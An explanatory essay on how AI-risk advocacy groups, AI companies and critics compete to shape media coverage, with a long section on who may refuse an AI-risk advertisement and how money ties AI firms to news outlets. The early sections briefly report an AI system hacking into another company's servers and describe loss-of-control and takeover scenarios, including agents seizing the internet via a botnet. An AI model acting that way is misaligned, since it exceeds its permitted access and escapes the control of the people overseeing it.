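# How advocates, AI companies and critics compete to shape what the public hears about AI risk

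## The groups, their messages and their channels

People argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence in news reports, advertisements, opinion pages and online video. The argument centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which in 2026 include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Much of it also concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The gravest claims are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Groups that warn about AI, the companies that build it and the critics of both compete to tell the public how seriously to take such claims, often through channels they don't control.

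### The dangers, and why nobody agrees on the odds

Most disaster scenarios involve either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person or state uses a capable AI to cause harm. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes a case in which Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such research could also lead to better vaccines, which is part of why misuse is hard to police.

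Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The system need not be malicious. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and that ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Real incidents have been far smaller. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, grouped that disclosure with similar ones from Anthropic and Meta, and noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

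The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, is the closest thing to a common reference. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from heise online, says it sorts the risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that malfunction includes loss of control as well as invented facts and faulty code. Veiga reports that the experts saw early signs of some capabilities relevant to loss of control, but none at a level that would let a system escape. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

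Some individuals give a number for what insiders call p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20% but calls all such figures wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, declines to give a figure and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

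These numbers estimate different things, because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two people with the same fears can therefore give different figures. There are also no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can at present verify or refute the scenarios scientifically, as the Greek site Newsbeast reported in *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is wrong to think of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If he is right, a single percentage depends on an unstated assumption about what companies and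 governments will do next.

### Groups that want a ban or a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes the hardest line. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then realised that making such a machine share human values would be difficult, which researchers now call the alignment problem. MIRI says it worked on this problem for two decades and failed to prevent what it regards as an emergency. It now believes that human extinction is the default outcome and that AI development should stop altogether until somebody solves alignment. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into making this case to a broad audience.

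MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a treaty it drafted, initially for the United States and China, gives a clearer picture of what a stop would involve in practice. Developers would have to report any training run that took more than 10²² arithmetical operations, and governments would forbid any above 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the limit. Governments would also move every cluster of chips above a modest size (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities. Signatories could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks against it. The draft allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, so it is milder than the slogan of stopping AI development altogether.

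ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, appears to ask for less. Its founder Andrea Miotti, writing for the British radio station LBC in September 2026, said that his proposal was "not about AI in general", which he called vital for defence, science and the economy. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls on governments to prohibit only superintelligence and argues that merely slowing progress towards it would leave the threat of extinction in place.

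The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, takes a similar position. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute also praises AI tools that help people solve pressing problems. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, makes a broader demand. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

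Whether a ban on superintelligence would be much narrower than a halt to frontier AI depends on where the law draws the line. The groups define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while ControlAI defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Inspectors can't measure either directly. MIRI's draft uses computing power as a stand-in, and at the level it proposes, the ban would also cover the training of ordinary commercial models.

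### The companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell frontier AI and warn about it. Amodei has defended this double role at length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among its risks. He argues that abstaining from building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian states. He also argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can draw its competitors towards safer habits, which he calls a "race to the top".

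By the autumn of 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and his November essay proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still rejects the first camp's demand for a stop or a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can build a very powerful AI safely with methods within reach. Amodei believes this is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. If he is right, a race to meet those standards would not be worth it if it also made superintelligence arrive sooner.

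Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the companies it governs. These critics otherwise want quite different things.

### Critics of the warnings

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. One is Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead direct attention to possible future harms. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing the documented problems of discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes.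 Open letters about the loss of civilisation followed. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

That is evidence of the order of events, but Kayser-Bril produces no document that shows intent, and he thinks executives more likely seized on a useful story than planned it together. Experiments can test the separate question of whether alarm about extinction crowds out concern for present harms. The Future of Life Institute's own statement lists lost civil liberties and human economic obsolescence alongside extinction.

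Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, represents critics who consider the fears overblown and the technology too useful to hold back. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he wrote that he respects people who sincerely expect extinction, but deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. He fears that AI will follow the path of nuclear power. He says oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, regulation then stifled it, and pollution from other fuels killed millions. He therefore supports a federal law that would stop individual American states from limiting AI development. The comparison supports his conclusion only if fear of AI is as poorly founded as he believes fear of nuclear plants was, which MIRI and ControlAI would deny.

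Ng and Kayser-Bril both suspect that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI. Kayser-Bril thinks it helps the companies escape rules on the harms their products do now, while Ng thinks it helps large companies obtain rules against the free distribution of open-source competitors.

Many people don't fit neatly into any of these camps. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, endorses ControlAI's campaign and advises two AI companies, xAI and Scale. Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026 over its approach to safety. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help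 the laboratories recruit. Ng himself finds AI-enabled warfare alarming. Political party doesn't reliably predict people's positions either. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) includes Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, among those calling for the ban, and Miotti also counts Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among them.

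### Paid, earned and owned media

Paid media is space, airtime or promotion that the speaker buys. It includes issue advertisements, which argue for a position on a public question rather than sell a product. The buyer chooses the words and usually the audience, within the seller's rules. Earned media is coverage that others choose to give without payment, such as news reports and interviews. PauseAI relies on earned media and tells its members that even small protests can get very good coverage because the subject is fairly new. Owned media is any channel the speaker controls, such as a website, newsletter or show. ControlAI, for example, publishes a weekly newsletter that it says has more than 200,000 readers.

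When a message passes from one kind of channel to another, it can reach more people, but the speaker loses some control over it. In his September essay, published on his own website, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Gulf News repeated the warning to its readers but put the damage at "billions of dollars".

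A sponsored video, which an independent creator makes and a group with a message pays for in whole or part, can combine paid, earned and owned media. It is paid media because of the money, but it has some of the standing of earned coverage because it appears on the channel of someone viewers already follow, and that person may write the script or turn the job down. If the sponsor also posts the video on its own website, it becomes owned media too. ControlAI says that it briefs journalists and creators and helps them to produce educational material. Such help is sponsorship only if money changes hands, and viewers cannot tell whether it did from the finished video unless the creator discloses it. Who had the final say over the script is therefore a better guide to a video's independence than the label "sponsored".

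### Gatekeepers, agendas and frames

A gatekeeper is anyone who can decide whether a message gets into a channel, such as an editor, station or platform. An editor can admit a message without endorsing it, as LBC did when it published Miotti's article in its opinion pages with a note that the views in it were not necessarily its own. Owned media also has gatekeepers, though they are less visible, because a newsletter needs an email provider and a video needs a platform.

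Researchers who study the effects of news use the term "agenda-setting" for the influence of coverage on which issues people think about. Coverage does this by changing an issue's salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues. Salience is distinct from opinion. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still care far more about rent, and a month of heavy coverage might make AI more important to that person without changing the belief. Attention does not guarantee a change in policy either. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, made headlines, but The Decoder, a news site about AI, judged that it had no impact on the pace of the industry.

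A frame is the angle from which a story presents an issue, and framing is the choice of that angle. A frame makes some causes and remedies prominent, and it can change while the facts stay the same. When the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement about extinction, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the story under the headline *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The Honolulu headline presents the technology as the danger and experts as the people to consult, while the Los Angeles headline presents the signatories' motives as the problem and encourages suspicion of the industry.

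Headlines can differ more than the stories beneath them. In September 2026 the Associated Press ran Veiga's report under a headline about new warnings reviving a "long-running debate", while Axios promised in its headline to explain how AI could kill everyone if the worst fears came true. Both outlets told readers in the articles that nobody can put a reliable number on the danger.

Each kind of evidence about this contest has limits. Rules and contracts establish who has the right to refuse or alter a message, but not how often anyone uses that right. Analyses of news text show what outlets published and whom they quoted, but not how readers interpreted it. A case history can establish the order of events, but order alone does not prove cause. Campaign records show what a group bought, what it paid and what success it claims. Experiments are the best evidence of cause because researchers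 decide at random who sees a message. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people who saw the message and people who did not, and it may shrink or vanish outside the study. Polls track opinion and salience across a whole population, but much besides media coverage changes between surveys.

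## Who may refuse an advertisement about AI risk

An advocate who wants the public to see a 30-second video advertisement with the single demand "ban superintelligence" must first find someone willing to sell the time or space. In most places, the seller is free to refuse. The extent of that freedom depends on the country, the medium and, in the United States, whether the buyer is running for office. The table compares how different sellers could treat this advertisement.

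| Where the spot goes | Who may refuse it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| US local station, bought by a candidate for Congress who appears in it | Nobody outright, though the station has some say over timing | Federal candidates have a right of access |
| US local station, bought by a charity | The station | Its own judgement |
| US network's broadcast of a sports final | The network, in some cases even if a candidate is buying | Its own judgement, or too few slots |
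| UK television | The broadcaster, which must refuse | A statutory ban on political advertising |
| UK cinema | The company that sells the screen time | Its own policy |
| Facebook in the European Union | Meta | Its withdrawal from political advertising |
| US subway | The transit agency | A ban on political advertising, if it is neutral and clear |

### A candidate's advertisement on a local station

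American law favours candidates over every other political advertiser. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, set out their right to airtime in *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022). The FCC may revoke a commercial station's licence under section 312(a)(7) of the Communications Act of 1934 if the station wilfully or repeatedly denies "reasonable access" to candidates for federal office. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the FCC that the television networks had failed to provide this access, and held that individual candidates can promptly enforce their right to it.

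Federal candidates are entitled to reasonable access, but not to any slot they like. A station may not ban them outright or limit in advance how many spots they can buy in a day, according to the *Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026), which the law firm Lerman Senter writes for broadcasters. A station may keep all political advertising out of its news programmes. Candidates for state and local office have no right of access, so a station could sell time in the race for governor and none in the race for the state legislature.

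Section 315 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*, gives candidates further rights, including state and local candidates once a station has opened their race to advertising. A station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer equal opportunities to the others, and it "shall have no power of censorship" over what candidates broadcast. For 45 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, it may charge candidates no more than its lowest price for the same kind of slot. Lerman Senter gives the example of a candidate who pays $200 for a 30-second radio spot in the morning rush hour. If a commercial advertiser paid $180 for an equivalent spot in the same week, the station owes the candidate $20.

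If a candidate for the House of Representatives brings the "ban superintelligence" spot to a local station, her rights depend on whether she is in it. They apply to what the FCC calls a "use", a positive appearance of at least four seconds in which viewers can identify the candidate's voice or likeness. A spot with only data centres and a slogan would not qualify, so the station could turn it down. If she speaks the slogan herself, the station cannot refuse the spot because it finds the message alarmist, and it cannot cut a line that says AI may kill everyone.

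To distance itself from the advertisement, the station may run a notice immediately before it explaining that federal law requires the station to carry it, provided the station does the same for every candidate in that race. Her opponents have seven days after the spot airs to ask for equivalent time. They can use that time to talk about taxes or anything else, so viewers aren't guaranteed a reply about AI.

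The equal opportunities rule also affects unpaid appearances. News programmes and genuine news interviews are exempt, and for decades the FCC treated interviews on entertainment shows as exempt too. In January 2026 it said it would more closely scrutinise programmes "motivated by partisan purposes". Lerman Senter reports that CBS then did not let a Texas Senate candidate appear on Stephen Colbert's show. A broadcaster might also turn away a candidate who hoped to warn about AI on a talk show, because the appearance could oblige it to give airtime to all of the candidate's opponents.

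Activists have run for office partly to obtain these rights. Randall Terry, a longtime opponent of abortion, ran in several Democratic presidential primaries in 2012 and used his candidacy to seek airtime for graphic advertisements. He was a qualified candidate in West Virginia, but WUSA, a station in Washington, D.C., refused him on the grounds that its signal reached only a negligible part of the state. The FCC ordered the station to sell him time, Next TV reported. The FCC considered it enough that the signal covered about 3% of West Virginia's population.

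An opponent of superintelligence could try the same thing. She would have to be eligible for the office, announce that she was running, and either qualify for the ballot or show that she was conducting a serious write-in campaign. Since 2022 the FCC has let stations count a campaign website and social media activity as evidence of a serious write-in campaign, although neither is enough alone. One member of the public, Kenia Trujillo, objected that this would make it too easy to qualify legally as a candidate, but running for office still takes a lot of work if the aim is to buy a 30-second television advertisement.

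### Who else gets the candidate's price

Political parties are now fighting over the discount. In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau issued a notice that extended the lowest rate to advertisements that parties coordinate with candidates and to some joint fundraising committees. Four Democratic candidates told the Fourth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, that the notice diluted their own right to discounted airtime, and on 25 August the court set the notice aside. On 4 September, 60 days before the general election, the Supreme Court suspended that ruling. The Desk's *Supreme Court restores lower political ad rates for party committees* (2026) reports that the justices thought the candidates had probably gone to court too early, before the full FCC had ruled on their complaint, and did not settle who deserves the discount.

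A good deal of money may depend on the eventual answer, because the Supreme Court had already removed the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with candidates. The law firm Wiley said in *Supreme Court Decision Renews Focus on Political Advertising and Lowest Unit Charge* that the two changes together could let parties buy more time at the lowest rate. That would benefit a party that made AI a campaign issue. Whatever the answer, advocacy groups and super PACs would still pay market rates, even for advertisements that include a candidate's face or voice.

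### Cable and streaming

Satellite television and satellite radio have the same duties to a candidate as broadcast stations, while cable operators have fewer. They don't have to give her access, but an operator that sells her time must treat her opponents equally, leave the content of her advertisement alone and charge its lowest rate near an election.

None of these rules covers a station's website or online stream. A station might therefore have to broadcast her spot over the air but be free to drop it from the stream of the same programme. A streaming service with no broadcast licence can refuse her as it can anyone else. As audiences leave broadcast television, the guarantee of airtime covers less of what people watch.

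### The same advertisement from a charity

A charity that brings the same spot to the local station has no right to airtime. The governing case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), which began with a similar advertisement. An organisation of business executives opposed to the Vietnam War wanted to buy one-minute spots on WTOP, a Washington radio station. WTOP refused, under a policy of not selling spots to people who wanted to argue about controversial issues. The Democratic National Committee separately asked the FCC to declare that broadcasters could not have such policies.

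The Court held that neither the Communications Act nor the First Amendment requires broadcasters to accept paid advertisements on public issues. It reasoned that people who could afford the airtime might monopolise it, and that deciding case by case who should speak and when would draw the government further into broadcasting. It also said that viewers and listeners are something of a captive audience, so the public interest requires broadcasters to keep a good deal of journalistic discretion.

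The Court also relied on the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover important public issues and fairly reflect differing views. WTOP argued that it had already aired plenty of criticism of the war. The 1973 decision still stands, but the FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, so a station that refuses the charity's spot today doesn't have to show that its own programmes fairly covered the case for a ban on superintelligence.

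The station need not give the charity a reason for refusing, but liability may well be one. In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a station may not cut defamatory material from a candidate's speech and is not liable for it. Stations have no such protection when the buyer is a charity or a super PAC. "Ban superintelligence" defames nobody, but if the charity also accused a named AI company of hiding evidence of danger, the company could sue both the charity and the station. Lerman Senter advises stations to ask for evidence of controversial factual claims and, where necessary, to insist on changes. If the House candidate made the same accusation in her own advertisement, the station would have to broadcast it unedited.

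If the station accepts the charity's spot, it must tell viewers who paid for it. A name on the screen is not enough without words such as "paid for by". One large radio company paid a $540,000 penalty for broadcasting advertisements for a proposed hydroelectric project without saying that the utility company had paid for them. The station must also put a list of the charity's directors or officers in a public file. The charity's donors can still remain anonymous, because the rules require the station to identify only the organisation that buys the time and the people who run it.

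### A network sports final

A sports final is the most attractive place to run the spot, and also where the seller is freest to refuse it. A network that carries the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, has several buyers for every slot. The charity has no more right to a slot there than it had at the local station.

A station may sometimes refuse even a candidate's advertisement. Randall Terry tried to buy time on WMAQ, a Chicago station, during the 2012 Super Bowl. The FCC ruled that he had not shown he was a genuine candidate in Illinois, and that WMAQ could have refused him even if he had. According to CommLawCenter's *FCC Rejects Randall Terry Political Complaint in Illinois* (2012), the agency accepted that a station with so few slots during the game might find it impossible to give every eligible candidate reasonable access. There was also no equivalent programme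 in which to offer opponents equal time. The ruling does not oblige stations to refuse, and the Christian Science Monitor (2012) reported that stations in four states planned to run Terry's advertisement during the game.

Networks often use their power to refuse an advertisement to get it changed. In 2017 Fox rejected a Super Bowl advertisement by 84 Lumber, a building-supplies company, because it showed migrants arriving at a border wall. The company broadcast a shorter version without the wall and sent viewers to its website for the ending. A network might likewise accept the AI spot with changes, perhaps with "ban" softened to "learn about". The advocate would then have to decide whether reaching the audience was worth giving up the demand.

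A seller can also refuse an advertisement because it threatens the seller's own business. In June 2026 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit, tried to buy time on the streaming service Paramount+ during a mixed martial arts event at the White House. Its advertisement criticised President Trump's treatment of the press and ended with a call to block the merger of Paramount Skydance, which owns the service, with Warner Bros. Discovery. TheWrap's *Freedom of the Press Foundation Accuses Paramount of Blocking Ad* reports the foundation's claim that Paramount+ rejected the advertisement, citing a conflict of interest.

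That leaves room for doubt about what else passed between the two sides, but not about the power to refuse. The foundation had no grounds for appeal under the FCC's political rules, because no candidate was buying the ad and Paramount+ is a streaming service. For the same reason, a media company that had just signed a large contract with an AI developer could refuse the "ban superintelligence" spot.

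Both rejected advertisers put their full advertisements online and told journalists about the refusal. A refused advertisement can therefore still get free news coverage, but the people who then look for it are likely to be fewer, and more sympathetic, than the audience of a live final.

### UK television and radio

British broadcasters have no discretion over political advertisements, because the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) bans them from television and radio. Section 321 defines "political" broadly. The ban covers any advertisement from a body whose objects are wholly or mainly political, and any advertisement directed towards a political end, whoever pays for it. Political ends include changing the law "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", influencing government policy and influencing public opinion on a matter of public controversy.

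The spot fails because its first word, "ban", asks for a change in the law. Asking only for an American ban would not help, since the definition of political advertising also covers foreign legislation. The ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, notes that "political" in the broadcast code has a wider meaning than "party political". A charitable purpose would not exempt the spot either. Prosser (2005), in *`Make Poverty History' Advertisements Breach Rules against Political Advertising*, reported that a coalition of charities broke the rules with advertisements against global poverty, a cause with far fewer opponents than a ban on superintelligence.

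A case about a proposed radio advertisement suggests that the charity would still risk refusal if it dropped the demand and asked viewers only for their views about AI. The advertisement sought information on the "marginalisation of Christians" at work. Inforrm (2013), a media law blog, reported that the Court of Appeal upheld its exclusion and held that the text must be judged objectively, whatever the advertiser's motives. A plain explanation of superintelligence might pass that test. It would still be barred if it came from an organisation with mainly political aims, such as PauseAI, because the Act also excludes advertisements from such organisations regardless of content.

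The decision usually comes before broadcast, so the public rarely learns which advertisements were refused. Under Radiocentre's *Political Advertising* guidance, for example, commercial radio stations need clearance for advertisements from charities and similar bodies whose motives or content someone could call political. The Act exempts public service advertisements by government departments, so the government could still pay to warn people about AI. It also exempts party political broadcasts, so a party with an allotted slot could use it to call for a ban.

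In practice, the advertising ban affects the two sides of the AI debate differently. An AI company may not buy a commercial to ask Parliament for lighter regulation, and a charity may not buy one to ask for a ban. But the company can advertise its chatbot on British television as often as it likes, and a cheerful commercial may make AI seem safe and useful without mentioning policy. Its opponents have no product to advertise, so they have no equivalent way to make AI seem dangerous.

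Animal Defenders International took a similar complaint to the European Court of Human Rights after the ban kept its advertisement about the treatment of primates off television. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that unrestricted political advertising could let wealthy groups distort public debate, and noted that the group could still use other media, including the internet. The American justices of 1973 had also feared that the rich would monopolise paid airtime, but they let each broadcaster decide whether to refuse such advertisements, a choice Parliament did not allow.

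### A UK cinema

The 2003 Act restricts advertisements only on television and radio, so the spot can legally play in a British cinema. The company that sells advertising for the cinema chain usually decides whether to accept it, and may apply its own policy.

In 2015, Digital Cinema Media, which sells screen time for large British chains, refused a Church of England advertisement in which people recite the Lord's Prayer, citing a policy against political and religious advertising. Under such a policy, it could also refuse a charity's advertisement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The charity could not complain that the law had silenced it, but it could take the advertisement to an independent cinema or to another sales company with looser rules.

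### Facebook in the European Union, and other platforms

The European Union allows political advertisements but requires disclosure. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers, among other things, messages designed to influence a legislative process, so it would cover a call to ban superintelligence. A platform may sell space for such a message, but must label it as political, publish who paid and how much, and obey strict limits on using personal data to choose the audience.

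Google and Meta decided to stop selling political advertising in the EU before those rules applied. Meta's withdrawal also covers advertisements about social issues. Meta complained of unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. If a charity tries to advertise the spot on Facebook in Belgium, for example, Meta will refuse it under its own policy, even though EU law permits the advertisement. The charity can still post the video for free, and followers can share it, but the charity can't pay to reach a wider audience.

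Both companies build frontier AI, so they may gain from a rule that keeps paid criticism of AI off their services. But the withdrawal applies equally to advertisements about immigration, climate and elections, so it was probably not aimed at critics of AI.

Social media platforms differ in how they treat issue advertisements. In the United States, Meta began requiring issue advertisers in 2018 to confirm their identity and attach a "paid for by" label. TikTok announced in 2019 that it would not accept paid political advertisements, including issue advertisements. The candidate's statutory rights do not apply on either service.

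ChatGPT now carries advertisements too, which gives an AI company the power to refuse them. OpenAI's policy keeps advertisements out of conversations on harmful or controversial topics. If OpenAI counts human extinction among those topics, someone who asks ChatGPT whether superintelligence could kill everyone would see no advertisements, including any that call for a ban.

### A subway

A public agency usually runs an American subway, and the First Amendment restrains government. Unlike a private network, a transit agency therefore can't refuse to show the spot on its video screens simply because officials dislike the message.

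A public transit agency can exclude political advertising as a class. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the Supreme Court let a city refuse a candidate's advertisement on its transit vehicles while selling the same space to businesses. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority adopted a ban on political advertisements in 2015. A House candidate who could insist on 30 seconds of local television has no similar right to advertise on a subway screen.

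Such a ban has to be neutral between viewpoints and clear enough for officials to apply consistently. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down a Detroit-area transit agency's ban on political advertising because officials had no workable way to decide what counted as political. "Ban superintelligence" is political under almost any definition, but an AI company's poster saying that AI will cure cancer is harder to classify because it might be promoting a product, a policy or both. An agency that accepted a poster urging lawmakers to welcome AI would struggle to justify rejecting one that urged them to ban it.

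### Refusals on the record

There is no reliable public account of a station, network or platform refusing an advertisement because it warned about AI. Some advertisements with such warnings have run. The National (2026) described a Future of Life Institute advertising campaign featuring Megan Garcia, who had sued technology companies and later settled with them.

The absence of reported refusals is some evidence that few have occurred, because a group that a network had turned away would have good reason to publicise it, as 84 Lumber and the Freedom of the Press Foundation did. But it is no evidence about advertisements that groups never submitted because they expected a refusal. In Britain, where any competent adviser would warn a campaign against trying television, most advertisements may fall into this category.

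Section 315 requires American broadcast stations to keep a public record of requests to buy time for messages on political matters of national importance, including national legislative issues, and to note whether they accepted or rejected each request. A systematic search of those files could reveal refusals that were never reported in the news. It would miss informal enquiries and most online advertising, and stations have to keep the records for only two years.

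The nearest reported case in Britain concerns Meta's Instagram rather than AI. In November 2025 the agency Insiders designed posters that imitated Instagram's outdoor advertising and criticised the platform over scams, identity theft and poor customer support. CMOtech UK's *Instagram safety campaign blocked over Meta influence concerns* (2025) reported that the campaign could not run, and that agencies involved had cited possible repercussions from Meta. If that is right, firms stopped the posters because they feared losing current or future business from Meta, not because a law or written policy required it. The same fear could keep an advertisement about AI off a billboard, and it would leave much less evidence than a formal rejection.

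AI companies' advertisements have also run into trouble, mostly after being accepted. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran "Dear Sydney", in which a father asks its Gemini chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers objected that a child's letter should be in her own words, and Google dropped the commercial from its Olympic schedule. In 2026 an advertisement by another AI company, Narwhal Labs, came down at Bristol Airport after complaints. In both cases the objections came from the audience, which has no formal power to refuse an advertisement but can create enough embarrassment to get it withdrawn.

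## Money ties between AI companies, donors and the media

The agencies that reportedly backed away from the Instagram parody posters feared losing Meta's business. News organisations may have similar fears, because AI companies pay many of them for advertisements and for licences to use their articles. At least one show belongs to an AI company. Some AI companies and some donors who worry about AI also give money to journalism.

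A company that pays a news outlet can pressure it directly by threatening to withdraw the money unless an editor drops a story. Editors can also censor themselves without any threat. An editor who knows that an AI company pays for part of the newsroom might give a critical story less space or never assign it, perhaps without noticing why. Money can also determine who does the reporting. When a donor pays for a journalist to cover AI, the choice of journalist and subject makes some stories more likely than others, even if the donor never discusses an article with her.

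Unlike a threat, which may be made by email, self-censorship usually leaves no record, so researchers have to look for it in patterns of coverage across many outlets.

### Advertising

AI companies don't generally publish what they spend at each news outlet, but some specialist outlets depend on technology advertisers. Google's Gemini has sponsored TBPN, a technology talk show that airs for three hours every weekday. Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy* put the show's advertising revenue at about $5 million in 2025 and said it was on course to exceed $30 million in 2026.

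The advertising industry also uses AI, which gives its trade press another reason to worry about restrictions. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development. MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) presented the proposed slowdown in its headline as a business problem for advertisers. People in advertising read MediaPost and would want to know how a slowdown might affect them, so the headline doesn't show that an advertiser influenced it.

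The same problem arises in any study of advertisers' influence, because coverage that pleases advertisers may also please readers. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by studying car safety recalls, which readers want to know about but manufacturers would prefer newspapers to say little about. The paper compared carmakers' advertising in American newspapers with those newspapers' coverage of recalls. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition with other newspapers for readers reduced this bias, while competition with online platforms for advertising increased it.

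Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, asked whether mutual funds that advertised more got more recommendations. They compared three personal finance magazines with two national newspapers and accounted for each fund's characteristics, its total advertising and how often the publication had mentioned it before. Past advertising predicted recommendations in the magazines but not in the newspapers. Favourable mentions brought the funds more money from investors. But the cost to readers was probably small, because the funds the magazines would otherwise have recommended performed about as well.

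Neither study had records of what advertisers and editors said to each other, so neither could separate direct pressure from self-censorship. Together they suggest an outlet is most open to advertisers' influence when it depends on a single industry for advertising and has few rivals for its readers. A show like TBPN would then be more exposed than a large newspaper. It is less clear how far the results apply to warnings about AI. A recall is an official finding that a car has a defect, whereas an editor might give little space to a warning about extinction because she thinks it is wrong.

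### Licences and lawsuits

Under a licence, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. The company may use them to train a model or to look up current information when someone asks its chatbot a question. The second use, which is part of inference, now matters more to publishers. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, discussed why training is becoming less prominent in them.

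*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a five-year deal from May 2024 under which OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, more than $250 million in cash and credits. OpenAI also pays at least $16 million a year to Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher now called People Inc. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta had already signed deals with seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today.

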